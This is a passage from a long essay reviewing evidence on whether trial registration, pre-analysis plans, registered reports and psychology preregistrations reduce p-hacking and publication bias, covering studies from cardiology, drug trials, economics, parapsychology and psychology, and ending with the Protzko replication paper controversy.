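The table is stronger evidence against the first explanation than against the second. Only one of the 30 earlier articles disclosed any financial ties between its authors and industry, so the articles don't show whether company involvement rose or fell.

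The type of outcome also changed. A rough sorting of Kaplan and Irvin's list suggests that 16 of the 30 earlier trials, but only 4 of the 25 later ones, had a primary outcome such as blood pressure or artery width, which drugs can change more easily than they can prevent deaths or heart attacks. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the share with a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the shift in outcomes explains little of the drop.

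Better medical care is harder to rule out as an explanation for the trend. If patients in both groups already receive good treatment, a new drug has less left to add. David Gordon of the NHLBI suggested that the early trials may have picked the "proverbial low-hanging fruit", according to Scientific American's *15-Year-Old "Transparency" Effort Seems to Curb Dubious Biomedical Findings*. Kaplan and Irvin answer that trials against a placebo and trials against standard care had similar results, but patients on placebo also benefit from better background care. They accept that better care could explain the trend. The NHLBI's role also changed. Outside investigators initiated most of the earlier trials, but the NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones and may have preferred questions on which experts were undecided.

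The Incidental Economist's *Pre-registration of clinical trials is associated with fewer positive findings* reports another suggestion, that many drugs work only in patients with certain genes, so the average result of a large trial hides the benefit. This may be true, but it applies equally to the trials from before 2000.

The best evidence for registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate. This does not show that the earlier investigators switched outcomes. Some of the earlier successes were certainly real, including a trial of a beta-blocker after heart attacks. The record of that class of drugs later helped carvedilol win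 approval.

The dates fit less well than they first appear to, because funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Investigators could have registered these trials only partway through. That could still have prevented outcome switching if nobody had seen the results, but it is not the same as registering before the first patient enrolled. Only one of these 18 trials found a benefit, as did one of the seven funded later.

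The 8% is also imprecise because it comes from only 25 trials, and the data are compatible with an underlying success rate of up to about 26%. Null results are common in very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 such trials (28%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Registration probably contributed to the drop in the heart trials, but the sample cannot show how much.

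### Drug trials registered early and late

Comparing registered with unregistered trials avoids relying on a single date. The Publication Plan's *trial registration may be associated with reduced publication bias* (2015) describes a study in which 70% of unregistered trials reported positive results, against 52% of registered ones. Some such comparisons find no gap, and a higher success rate could also mean that the unregistered trials tested better treatments. Tests for a jump at 1.96 are less exposed to that problem, because better treatments should move the whole curve without creating a jump there.

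Decker and Ottaviani applied these tests to 10,120 p-values for the primary outcomes of 4,810 middle- and late-stage drug trials run before approval. They took the results from ClinicalTrials.gov instead of journals, so no editor had selected them. They counted a trial as preregistered if its first entry appeared on or before its start date. By this definition, 3,604 trials were preregistered and 1,206 were registered late.

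The curve was 54% higher just above 1.96 than just below it among the late trials, but it had no significant jump among the preregistered trials, even though that group was three times as large and a jump would have been easier to detect. The 54,337 p-values for secondary outcomes showed no jump in either group. This fits the idea that researchers work hardest on the result that decides whether a trial succeeds.

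The timing of late registration suggests the same conclusion. Decker and Ottaviani split the late trials into those that registered within the first 10% of the trial's duration and those that registered later. The jump came almost entirely from the later half, whose teams could have seen more of their data before registering. The two halves were too small for the difference to be conclusive.

In a caliper test of results with test statistics between 1.76 and 2.16, 63.3% of those from late trials were significant, and the share was 8.6 percentage points lower for preregistered trials. Adjusting for blinding, independent data monitoring and the disease studied hardly changed the gap.

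Timely registration may go with honest reporting simply because careful organisations do both. Decker and Ottaviani addressed this with sponsor fixed effects, which give every sponsor its own baseline so that only differences between trials by the same sponsor count. Suppose company A registers every trial on time and 50% of its results in the window are significant, while university B registers every trial late and 65% are. In a simple comparison, registration would appear to account for the 15-point gap. With fixed effects, A and B contribute nothing to the estimate, because neither has both timely and late trials. Company C would contribute if 52% of these results were significant in its timely trials and 62% in its late ones.

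With sponsor fixed effects, the estimated gap was between 10 and 12 points. But only 844 of the 1,033 results remained, and the 95% confidence interval for the largest estimate runs from about 26 points lower to 2 points higher. The estimate also depends on the window, which was 0.20 on either side of 1.96. With a window of 0.10 the gap disappears or reverses, and with 0.40 it is close to zero. Decker and Ottaviani expect wide windows to dilute the effect, but that does not explain the result at 0.10. The jump in the late trials is therefore better established than the claim that it persists within sponsors.

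The researchers do not claim to have proved that registration caused the difference. Proof would require comparing the same trial with and without registration, and nobody can randomly assign trials to go unregistered. Patchy enforcement of the law did not provide a natural experiment either. Sponsor fixed effects control only for what all of a sponsor's trials have in common, so they do not account for some teams at a large company or university being more careful than others. The registry contains too little information about individual researchers to compare trials run by the same person.

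The sample is also unusual. Only 9.5% of the eligible trials had posted an exact p-value for a primary outcome, and these tended to be larger and better designed than the rest. Decker and Ottaviani therefore expect p-hacking to be worse among the trials they could not examine.

### The journals' rule and company sponsorship

The journals' 2005 registration requirement offers a different test because it applied to everyone who wanted to publish in them. After registering their own analysis plan, Albert Fang, Grant Gordon and Macartan Humphreys compared the p-values that medical journals published before and after the requirement. According to Decker and Ottaviani, the three found no evidence that it had reduced publication bias.

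Commenters on Gelman's post had already given reasons why the comparison might miss a real effect. Year of publication alone makes it hard to separate the effect of the rule from other changes around 2005. Editors and reviewers might still prefer significant results, so the journals would publish different trials with similar p-values. Trials that the leading journals rejected as unregistered or disappointing might also appear elsewhere, and a study of the leading journals alone would miss them.

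Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, measured the size of effects instead of their significance. She compared trials in which different organisations tested the same two drugs against each other. For example, in published adult trials with a link to the manufacturer of paroxetine, the drug in Study 329, 47% of patients responded to it and 31% responded to placebo. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%. Sponsorship was therefore associated with a 14-point increase in the drug's advantage over placebo, from 2 points to 16.

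Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its manufacturer was involved than when the same drug faced the same rival without that involvement. This is about half of the average advantage of 0.35. Trial length, dose and patients' characteristics did not explain the gap, but Oostrom estimated that adding unpublished trials would shrink it by 50% to 90%, depending on how many there are and how closely they resemble the ones she could find.

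Oostrom found that the effect of sponsorship was significantly smaller in trials published after 2005. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Only 12% of the trials in her sample were registered, and these were about ten years more recent on average. The effect kept falling after a 2007 law required sponsors to post results. She acknowledges that she cannot separate the effect of registration from that of these other moves towards openness.

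### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Oostrom used the same outcome for all trials of a given type of drug wherever she could, whichever outcome the article emphasised, so outcome switching could have little effect on her figures. Her result mainly concerns trials that were never published. Decker and Ottaviani's tests detect both missing and altered results, but only near the significance threshold. Kaplan and Irvin counted successful trials, and that number also depends on how well the treatments work.

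The source of the results matters too. If registration made every investigator report honestly but editors still favoured significant findings, the results on ClinicalTrials.gov would show no sign of selective reporting, while the p-values in journals would hardly change. Decker and Ottaviani's result and the null result from the journals could then both be right.

Fang and his co-authors estimated the effect of requiring registration, which differs from the effect of registering because, as Mathieu's audit showed, many investigators ignored the requirement or met it badly. Decker and Ottaviani compared trials that had registered on time with trials that had not. This comes closer to the effect of registering, but the comparison also reflects other differences between investigators who register on time and those who don't. The larger jump among trials that registered very late is some reason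 to think that registration itself matters, since a simple split between good and bad teams would not predict it so directly.

### Plans in economics

Economists can register a trial without a pre-analysis plan. The American Economic Association opened a registry for randomised trials in 2013 and has required registration for field experiments submitted to its journals since 2018. Researchers must fill in only a few basic fields, and about half attach a plan.

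In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined preregistration and pre-analysis plans separately. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Of these articles, 83 were preregistered, and 44 of the 83 had a plan. The team counted a study as preregistered if it was registered before the trial ended, a looser standard than the medical journals' rule. Only 29 articles were registered before the trial started, and their results still bunched near the 5% threshold.

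Registration alone made no detectable difference. Among the 3,870 results with z-scores between 1.46 and 2.46, those from preregistered studies were two percentage points less likely to be significant, which could easily be chance (p = 0.45). The team also used the distribution of results to estimate publication bias, meaning how much more likely a significant result is to be published than a non-significant one. The last column below gives that ratio as the number of non-significant results that would be published for every 100 significant ones if researchers had produced equal numbers of each.

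| Type of study | Articles | Relative chance of publication if significant | Non-significant results published per 100 significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 | 60 |
| Preregistered, no plan | 39 | 2.09 | 48 |
| Preregistered, with a plan | 44 | 1.38 | 72 |

The caliper test also gave evidence in favour of plans. Among preregistered studies, results near the 5% threshold were about ten percentage points less likely to be significant if the study had a plan. There was no such difference at the 10% threshold.

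This comparison leaves out the largest group, the studies that were not preregistered. When Brodeur and colleagues included them, studies with a plan did no better on the caliper test than unregistered studies. The plans may have reduced p-hacking, or the 39 studies registered without a plan may have been unusually bad. Some researchers may register a minimal entry to satisfy a journal or make their work look more credible, and change nothing else. In the publication-bias estimates, however, studies with a plan did better than both unregistered studies and those registered without a plan.

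Economists' registry entries are often too vague to restrict much. A researcher who registers "health outcomes" can later report almost any health outcome, unlike one who registers "incidence of cardiac arrest". About a third of the results in preregistered articles used an outcome that the entry did not mention. Even so, Brodeur's team found no clear link between how precise an entry was and bunching at the 5% significance threshold. Registered studies reported more results than unregistered ones, an average of 59 per article against 48, which may mean that their authors discarded fewer.

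Randomised trials in leading economics journals also have less room for improvement than other economic research. About half of the test statistics in the sample were null results, and earlier work had found less p-hacking in randomised trials than in studies that infer causes from observational data. Decker and Ottaviani cite similar evidence from Eliot Abrams, Jonathan Libgober and John List, who found that registration with the Association did not affect signs of p-hacking in a random sample of economics trials.

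Brodeur and colleagues describe their study as exploratory. They wrote a plan after collecting the test statistics but before recording which articles were preregistered, and they cannot prove that they posted it before doing any analysis. The finding that favours pre-analysis plans comes from a comparison of studies with and without such plans, based on 83 articles. The original plan did not include this comparison, which they added after suggestions from other researchers.

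They also warn that a mandate might not reproduce the benefit, citing a variant of Goodhart's law, the idea that an indicator stops being reliable once people have to meet it. Researchers who now write detailed plans do so by choice and may be more careful anyway. Under a mandate, reluctant researchers could comply with vague plans. Writing plans also takes time, which is hardest for junior researchers and those with little funding.

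Brodeur and colleagues nevertheless suggest requiring registrations to include a sufficiently detailed plan and having authors identify any result that was not in it. To check compliance, they propose that journals either send the plan to reviewers or have the article checked separately, as some already do with data. PRE-REPORT found no evidence that sending reviewers a trial's registered outcomes helped, so the separate check seems more likely to work.

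## Registered reports and the share of positive findings

Brodeur and colleagues wanted journals to check each finished article against its plan. Registered reports make that check part of peer review, which begins before the study.

### How the two stages work

At Stage 1, researchers submit an introduction, hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan before collecting data or, if the data already exist, before analysing them. According to Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, reviewers should check that the hypotheses are precise, that another expert could repeat the study from the description, that the sample is large enough (some journals require 90% power), and that the plan states what the researchers will conclude from each possible result. Reviewers can ask for revisions while the study is still easy to change, and the journal then either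 rejects the plan or grants in-principle acceptance.

In-principle acceptance commits the journal to publishing the article whether or not the results support the hypotheses, provided that the authors follow the plan and draw conclusions that fit the evidence. The authors usually deposit the approved plan in a repository and then run the study. According to Syed and Frankenhuis (2025), in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, authors who need to change something should ask the editor, who may approve the change, consult the reviewers or withdraw the acceptance.

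At Stage 2 the authors submit the same text with the results and a discussion. Reviewers check whether the authors kept to the plan and whether the conclusions follow, but they may not reopen the hypotheses or the methods. An editor cannot reject the article because the result is null, or because a reviewer finds a design weakness that everyone missed at Stage 1. Normally the authors only have to discuss the weakness.

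Editors can still reject an article if the authors departed from the plan without good reason, overstated their findings, or failed a quality check that the plan contained. For example, psychologists testing whether caffeine improves memory for lists of words might plan to check that participants remember more words after studying a list twice than after studying it once. If they do not, the test was probably too crude to detect an effect of caffeine either. In drug trials, the ability to detect a real effect is called assay sensitivity. The check must not depend on the caffeine result, or editors could use it to reject unwelcome findings. Rejection at this stage, known as Stage 2, is rare. Chambers handles registered reports for three journals, none of which had rejected one at Stage 2 when he and Tzavella wrote.

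Authors may add any number of unplanned analyses if they label them exploratory, but the abstract cannot report only the exploratory ones. Reviewers may suggest more analyses, but authors need to run these only if they want to draw a conclusion that depends on them.

### What the format adds to registration

A researcher who only registers a plan still has to find a journal willing to publish the results. In-principle acceptance removes that pressure on authors and stops editors and reviewers from selecting studies by their results.

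A variant called results-blind review separates these two effects. The authors finish the study first, and the reviewers then judge it without seeing the results. This prevents the journal from favouring significant findings, but the authors have already seen their data and may have tried many analyses before choosing one.

Registered reports have limitations. Journals can still select by topic at Stage 1, and authors can withdraw. Readers cannot always see the approved plan. In 2018, only half of 70 journals with the format required authors to make it public, although Chambers and Tzavella later found that 87% of 213 journals did. Review has not made hypotheses noticeably clearer. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) could clearly identify an average of 69% of hypotheses in registered reports and 68% in ordinary articles. She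 points out that the ordinary articles may look clear because some authors wrote their hypotheses after seeing the results.

Authors also do not always keep to their plans. Peter Clayson's team checked 92 published brain-recording studies and found that only 15 fully matched what the researchers had registered, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. The 92 studies include both registered reports and studies that were only preregistered, so the count does not show how much Stage 2 review helps.

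### Parapsychology tried it first

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested in 1966 that journals judge research by its procedures alone. Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, proposed a similar policy in 1974. Researchers would write up their hypotheses and design in advance, and begin the study only after an editor had promised to publish whatever they found. He and his colleague Sybo Schouten founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which formally adopted the policy in 1976 and published its last article under it in 1992–93.

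Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, compared the journal's 25 registered papers with 35 others from the same years. Two of the three researchers coded the papers without knowing which were registered. In the registered papers, 8.4% of 131 hypothesis tests were significant, compared with 28.4% of 232 in the others. The journal had no second round of review and apparently did not keep the plans, so nobody can check whether authors followed them.

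Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, made a similar comparison for a registry that opened at the University of Edinburgh in 2012. The registry does not promise publication, but its administrators review every confirmatory plan, ask for revisions to nearly all of them, and do not let researchers change a plan once testing has begun. Of 100 registered hypotheses, 16% had significant support, compared with 46.6% of 204 hypotheses in unregistered studies from the same nine journals. Because some experiments tested several hypotheses, Wiseman and Watt also counted experiments with at least one supported hypothesis, which made up 33% of the registered experiments and 63% of the unregistered ones. Watt runs the registry. Of its 53 confirmatory studies, 15 had posted no results.

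These figures are useful because parapsychology comes close to a natural control group. If nobody has psychic abilities, sound experiments should produce a significant result only about 5% of the time. The 8.4% is compatible with 5% (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 16.8%). The 16% is too high (9.4% to 24.7%), but reviewing a plan does not stop participants from picking up clues by ordinary means. The unregistered studies are much further from 5%.

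Parapsychology also helped bring the format back. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that appeared to show people sensing future events. Critics attributed the results to flexible analysis and pointed out that much of mainstream psychology used the same methods. *Cortex* and *Perspectives on Psychological Science* independently developed registered reports in 2012 and, along with *Social Psychology*, began to offer them in 2013.

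### Positive findings in psychology and sport science

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology, published by November 2018, with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. They found the ordinary articles by searching for phrases such as "test the hypothesis", and recorded whether the data supported the first hypothesis in each article. It was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Among registered reports that were not direct replications of earlier studies, the figure was 50%.

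The 96% is hard to believe whatever one thinks of registered reports. If a share t of the hypotheses is true, and nobody selects results, the expected share of positive findings is

t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05

Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power would find positive results only 80% of the time. To reach 96%, psychologists would need to be right almost every time and run studies that almost never missed an effect. A rate of 44% is possible without either condition. With 90% power, it would mean that about 46% of the hypotheses were true.

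Scheel's study had weaknesses that could have widened the gap. Only three journals supplied both kinds of article, so the journals may have differed in their standards. The coders knew which kind they were reading. Researchers may also put their successful hypothesis first in an ordinary article, whereas in a registered report they have to keep to the order in the plan.

O'Mahony dealt with two of these problems in her doctoral research at Cardiff University, where Chambers works. She matched each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related fields with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, on topics as similar as possible, and coded every hypothesis. Some articles had no hypotheses, which left 140 registered reports and 241 ordinary articles. On average, 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report had full or partial support, compared with 78% in an ordinary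 article. For full support alone, the figures were 35% and 62%. Her coders were not blinded either, and she had not preregistered the analysis.

Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for sport and exercise science in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, itself a registered report. They found only ten registered reports that tested hypotheses.

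| Comparison | Hypotheses counted | Support in registered reports | Support in other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiseman and colleagues, parapsychology | All | 8% of 131 | 28% of 232 |
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | First in each article | 44% of 71 | 96% of 152 |
| O’Mahony, psychology and health | All, averaged by article | 46% (140 articles) | 78% (241 articles) |
| Tsai and colleagues, sport science | First in each article | 70% of 10 | 86% of 59 |
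| Tsai and colleagues, sport science | All | 54% of 41 | 79% of 162 |

Every comparison found a smaller share of positive findings in registered reports than in standard reports. Scheel's 52-point gap is the largest, but O'Mahony's 32-point gap is probably a better estimate of the difference within a journal. The sport science comparison included only ten registered reports, and its gap for first hypotheses could be due to chance (p = 0.095). Syed and Frankenhuis also mention a comparison by Liu and colleagues, with figures of 63% and 86%, but they distrust it because its coders recorded only 89% of the registered reports as preregistered, when by definition all of them are.

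### Rival explanations

Authors who know that a journal will publish a null result may use the format for hypotheses they doubt, which could account for much of the gap. If the ordinary articles had tested equally risky hypotheses with equal power, journals could have printed only about one in 30 of the unsupportive results to reach 96%, assuming that they printed every supportive one. Selection that severe is possible, especially if authors also rewrote hypotheses to fit their data, but less would be needed if the registered reports tested riskier hypotheses. Riskier hypotheses cannot explain the whole gap, because reaching 96% without selection or rewriting would require testing almost only true hypotheses with nearly perfect power. They also do not easily explain the gap in parapsychology, because if psychic abilities do not exist, all the hypotheses are false and none is riskier than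 another.

Replications are a special case of the same explanation, since researchers often replicate findings they suspect are wrong. However, removing replications from Scheel's sample changed the share of positive findings by only six points.

Low statistical power would also produce null results, but it is an unlikely explanation here because registered reports tend to have larger samples than ordinary articles, and reviewers examine the sample size before the study starts. Higher power should, other things being equal, raise the share of positive findings. But O'Mahony cites a census in which only about 40% of the journals offering the format set a minimum for power.

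Self-selection is harder to dismiss, because careful researchers may prefer registered reports and would have reported null results honestly anyway. Chambers and Tzavella suggest comparing both kinds of article by the same authors. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues did this in part, but they compared the quality of the work, not its results. According to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), they asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 comparison articles. Half of the comparison articles came from the same lead authors, and the others covered similar topics in the same journals.

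Each reviewer read one registered report and one matched article in random order. They rated each on eight criteria before seeing the results, seven more afterwards and four at the end. The registered reports had the higher average on all 19. The difference was large for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality, but for novelty it was small enough to be due to chance. The matching makes it less likely that better authors explain the whole difference. However, most reviewers correctly guessed which article was the registered report, so their opinion of the format may have influenced their scores. Chambers and Tzavella note that the advantage also appeared among reviewers who were neutral or sceptical about the format. Soderberg worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes registered reports.

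O'Mahony looked for a more direct sign of selective reporting, which was whether authors had changed their hypotheses after seeing the results. She found some evidence of this among 12 ordinary articles and none among 12 registered reports. This supports the idea that the format changes behaviour, but the sample is tiny.

### What a randomised comparison would need

Soderberg's team called for a randomised trial in 2021, and none seems to have been published since. In September 2025 Syed and Frankenhuis still described the evidence as promising but limited, because no study had ruled out differences in the hypotheses or the researchers' diligence.

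Such a trial would have to recruit researchers willing to publish by either route, and record their hypotheses before randomly assigning the researchers to a registered report or to ordinary submission. If the organisers assigned people earlier, those guaranteed publication might choose riskier questions. That would be a real effect of the format, but it would be mixed up with any effect on honest reporting. The organisers would also need to follow every study to the end, including unpublished ones, and have someone who did not know the assignments compare the reported hypotheses with the recorded ones.

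A randomized trial of registered reports would have to record the control group's hypotheses, which is already a form of preregistration. Researchers who know that someone holds a copy of their plan may behave better than they otherwise would, making registered reports look less useful than they are. Sample size is a smaller obstacle, since the trial would need a little over 90 studies in each group to detect a fall in the share of positive findings from 70% to 50% with 80% power. But journals would have to agree to choose at random which sound plans receive in-principle acceptance.

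### Uptake and delay

By 2021, 295 journals offered registered reports, but only 81 had published a completed one, for a total of 483 articles. In 2025 Syed and Frankenhuis put the number of journals at over 300, most of them in psychology. The format remains rare in other fields. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, judge the evidence for registered reports much clearer than that for preregistration alone, but they report very low uptake of both in their field.

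Time is one likely reason. Stage 1 review typically adds several months before researchers can start collecting data, which is a serious problem on a two-year contract or a grant that requires an immediate start. In clinical research, the ethics committee and the journal may each insist on approving the exact protocol, so a change requested by one can require new approval from the other. Large samples also raise the cost. Even so, the format does not seem to exclude junior researchers. PhD students and postdocs were the first authors of 78% of the registered reports submitted to *Cortex*, compared with 67% of a sample of its ordinary articles.

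It is less clear whether the whole process takes longer. Researchers with an ordinary article may submit it to one journal after another until one accepts, while those with in-principle acceptance already have a publisher. Syed and Frankenhuis say there are no good data on total time to publication, partly because it is hard to decide which articles to compare. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews plans independently of any journal, has tried to shorten the wait by letting authors book reviewers for a future submission date. If the reviews are favourable, the authors can publish in any participating journal without further peer review.

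## Preregistration without peer review in psychology

Most preregistered studies in psychology do not go through the review that defines a registered report. The Open Science Framework (OSF), a repository run by the Center for Open Science, held 38 preregistered plans in 2012 and 36,675 by the end of 2019. Some journals print a badge on articles that link to a plan. How much a plan restricts its author depends on how much it specifies and whether the author follows it.

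### How much the plans specify

Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, argue that a plan has to cover every phase of the research, allow only one reading and rule out alternatives. "We will use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale" meets none of these requirements, because the researcher can still drop some of its questions, combine the answers in different ways or choose how to treat missing ones.

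Bakker's team scored plans from 0 to 3 on each of 29 choices that psychologists can exploit. The table applies their scoring rules to invented examples of wording about outliers.

| Score | What the plan says about outliers |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | "We will remove outliers" |
| 2 | "We will remove scores more than three standard deviations from the mean" |
| 3 | The same, with a promise to use no other method |

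They compared 53 plans written on a form with hardly any instructions and 52 written on a form with 26 detailed questions. The median plan averaged 0.57 points per choice on the loose form and 0.81 on the detailed one, and the best plan averaged 1.47. The detailed form helped most where it asked a direct question. On the criteria for drawing a conclusion, such as the significance threshold, the average score was 0.17 on the loose form and 1.08 on the detailed one. No plan on either form promised not to switch to another primary outcome, so every plan scored 0 on that item. That scoring is harsh, since many readers would assume a plan rules out whatever it doesn't mention, but researchers do not always read their own plans that way. The hypotheses were also hard to identify, and two coders working separately counted the same number in only 14% of the plans.

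Longer forms seem to help further. *Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom Through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative Template*, published in 2026, compared 103 plans written on PRP-QUANT, an extensive template for quantitative studies, with 52 written on the OSF's form. The PRP-QUANT plans were more restrictive, and among them the 29 peer-reviewed plans were more restrictive than the other 74. But researchers chose their own template in both this study and Bakker's, and more careful researchers may prefer the longer form.

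The largest audit, *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), examined 300 psychology studies and their plans. It found that many plans lacked the detail somebody would need to run the study from the plan alone. Plans written with more comprehensive templates were typically more detailed. Simonsohn (2024), in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre-registrations Critique*, pointed out that 85% of the OSF plans in the sample came from a contest that paid researchers $1,000 for publishing a preregistered study. The Center for Open Science had screened those plans for completeness and let researchers fix the gaps. The plans from AsPredicted, a rival site with an eight-question form, had not been screened this way. In his reply, van den Akker conceded that the data could not support strong causal claims about templates, and said that the article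 had not made any.

Simonsohn helped design AsPredicted, so he has a stake in short forms, but he also argues that few people will check an article against a long plan. He looked up the AsPredicted plan that the audit had rated worst, at the equivalent of 8 points out of 100. It named the hypothesis (that circling "we" rather than "I" in a text improves spatial memory), the outcome, the two conditions, the analysis and a target of 130 participants. These details are enough to rule out all four kinds of flexibility that he and his colleagues simulated in *False-Positive Psychology*. The audit had also marked plans down for not stating a 5% threshold, which nearly every behavioural scientist uses anyway.

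He is right that a score of 8 makes this plan seem less detailed than it was. However, by his own account, the plan did not specify whether the researchers would exclude any participants, and exclusions are among the things psychologists most often change without disclosing it.

### Whether researchers keep to them

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked the first articles to earn a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science*, published between 2015 and 2017, against their 38 plans. They excluded 11 plans, four because it was unclear which document was the final plan and seven because they lacked basic details such as a sample size or an analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plan throughout, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 (89%) had at least one deviation that the article did not fully disclose.

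| Part of the study | No clear deviation | All deviations disclosed | Undisclosed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusion criteria | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Claesen's team sent its assessments to the original researchers and changed 14 of 162 codes in response. Some researchers said a reviewer had asked them to depart from the plan. Others had thought a step too routine to mention, such as removing duplicate entries from the same internet address. So the 89% includes a lot of harmless deviation. It also leaves out some real flexibility, because the team gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, and an author who planned "a regression" could report any regression without deviating.

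Van den Akker's team later checked 300 studies and also found frequent undisclosed deviations, mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusions. These were no rarer in newer studies. Robert Heirene and colleagues reviewed 20 gambling studies and found undisclosed deviations in 65%, with some improvement between 2017 and 2020. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of the articles either kept to the plan or disclosed every departure from it.

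The 2026 template study could trace 19 published articles to their plans, and 14 of them (74%) had undeclared deviations. As with trial registries, detailed plans can raise the count because they make more deviations detectable. Nineteen articles are also too few to show whether longer templates or peer review improve adherence.

Meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of earlier studies, also need plans because their data are already published, and a researcher who knows the literature can often guess how including or excluding a study will change the average. Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues (2025), in *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses*, found 1,403 psychology meta-analyses published in 2021, of which 382 (27%) had a plan that readers could find. They compared a random 100 of those 382 articles with their plans on 23 decisions. The median plan covered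 13. Nearly all plans specified the outcomes of interest, but only 37% specified how to test for publication bias, and 18% specified how to handle a study with several effect sizes.

All 100 meta-analyses deviated from their plans, with a median of nine deviations, eight of them undisclosed. The team also counted it as a deviation when an article reported a decision that the plan had left open. The median plan left ten decisions open, so many of the nine deviations are probably gaps in the plan rather than departures from it. The distinction matters little to a reader, because in both cases the researchers could have decided after seeing the results.

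### Whether preregistered studies report different results

If plans are this loose, they may not change what researchers report. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues paired 193 preregistered studies with 193 non-preregistered ones that had similar reference lists. They left out registered reports.

| | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
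| Share of results that were positive | 69% | 68% |
| Effect size as a correlation, mean | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Effect size as a correlation, median | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Sample size, median | 216 | 116 |
| Sample size based on a power analysis | 55% | 23% |

Preregistered studies had clearly larger samples than studies that were not preregistered, and their sample sizes were better planned. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of positive results or in effect size, and the team concluded that preregistration did not appear to prevent p-hacking. In economics, registration without a detailed plan had likewise made no detectable difference.

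The comparison is less decisive than that conclusion suggests. Its 99% confidence interval is compatible with a share of positive results anywhere from about 55% to 79% in the preregistered studies. In addition, the coders counted only results that matched a planned hypothesis in preregistered articles, while in the others they counted almost every test in the results section. Many of those tests were probably minor ones that nobody had a reason to p-hack. Including them would lower the share of positive results in the ordinary articles and could hide a real gap.

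The preregistered studies' larger samples could also hide a difference in selective reporting. If the true correlation is 0.2, a study of 116 people has about a 58% chance of a significant result and a study of 216 people about 84%. Without selective reporting, the preregistered studies should therefore have had a higher rate of positive results than the ordinary ones, so equal rates could mean that selective reporting raised the rate more in the ordinary studies. The team adjusted for sample size and still found no difference, but called this a crude test.

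Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found that 64% of preregistered articles and 79% of non-preregistered articles reported a positive result. The median effect sizes were 0.16 and 0.36, respectively. Their sample included registered reports, and they drew the non-preregistered articles at random from 90 journals instead of matching them to the preregistered ones. They coded one key result per article.

The difference in positive results comes mostly from the ordinary articles, where the rate was 79% in Schäfer and Schwarz's study and 68% in van den Akker's. Counting only one key result would produce a higher rate, because that is the result authors most want to be significant. The difference in effect sizes comes mostly from the preregistered articles, where the medians were 0.16 and 0.28. Registered reports explain little of this difference, since their average effect in Schäfer and Schwarz's sample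 was close to that of other preregistered studies (0.18 against 0.22). The two teams probably collected different kinds of preregistered study, perhaps from fields with different typical effects. Nobody can check this, because Schäfer and Schwarz did not disclose which studies they coded.

### The Protzko retraction

In November 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, which seemed to supply better evidence. Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported that several laboratories had tested 16 new effects and then repeated the tests, using large samples, preregistration, confirmatory tests and open methods. They credited these practices with a high rate of successful replication, and stated that they had preregistered all their analyses, both in the individual studies and for the project as a whole. The paper's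 authors included Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, a co-author of *False-Positive Psychology*.

Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer found no plan for the central claim. The project's documents neither mentioned a link between rigorous practices and replicability nor defined replicability. Jessica (2023) reviewed the same files in *Of course it's preregistered just give me a sec*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog. A 2018 plan described an analysis that ended up in the appendix, and a 2019 document listed exploratory analyses that the paper did not contain. The files with the main results appeared about a year later.

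The missing definition mattered because the authors could have counted successes in several ways. They counted a replication as successful if it was significant in the predicted direction, even if the earlier confirmatory study had found no effect. They also included laboratories' replications of their own effects, and pooled repeated tests of one effect with tests of different effects. Such choices can change a replication rate substantially. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied 13 definitions of success to one set of replications, and the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

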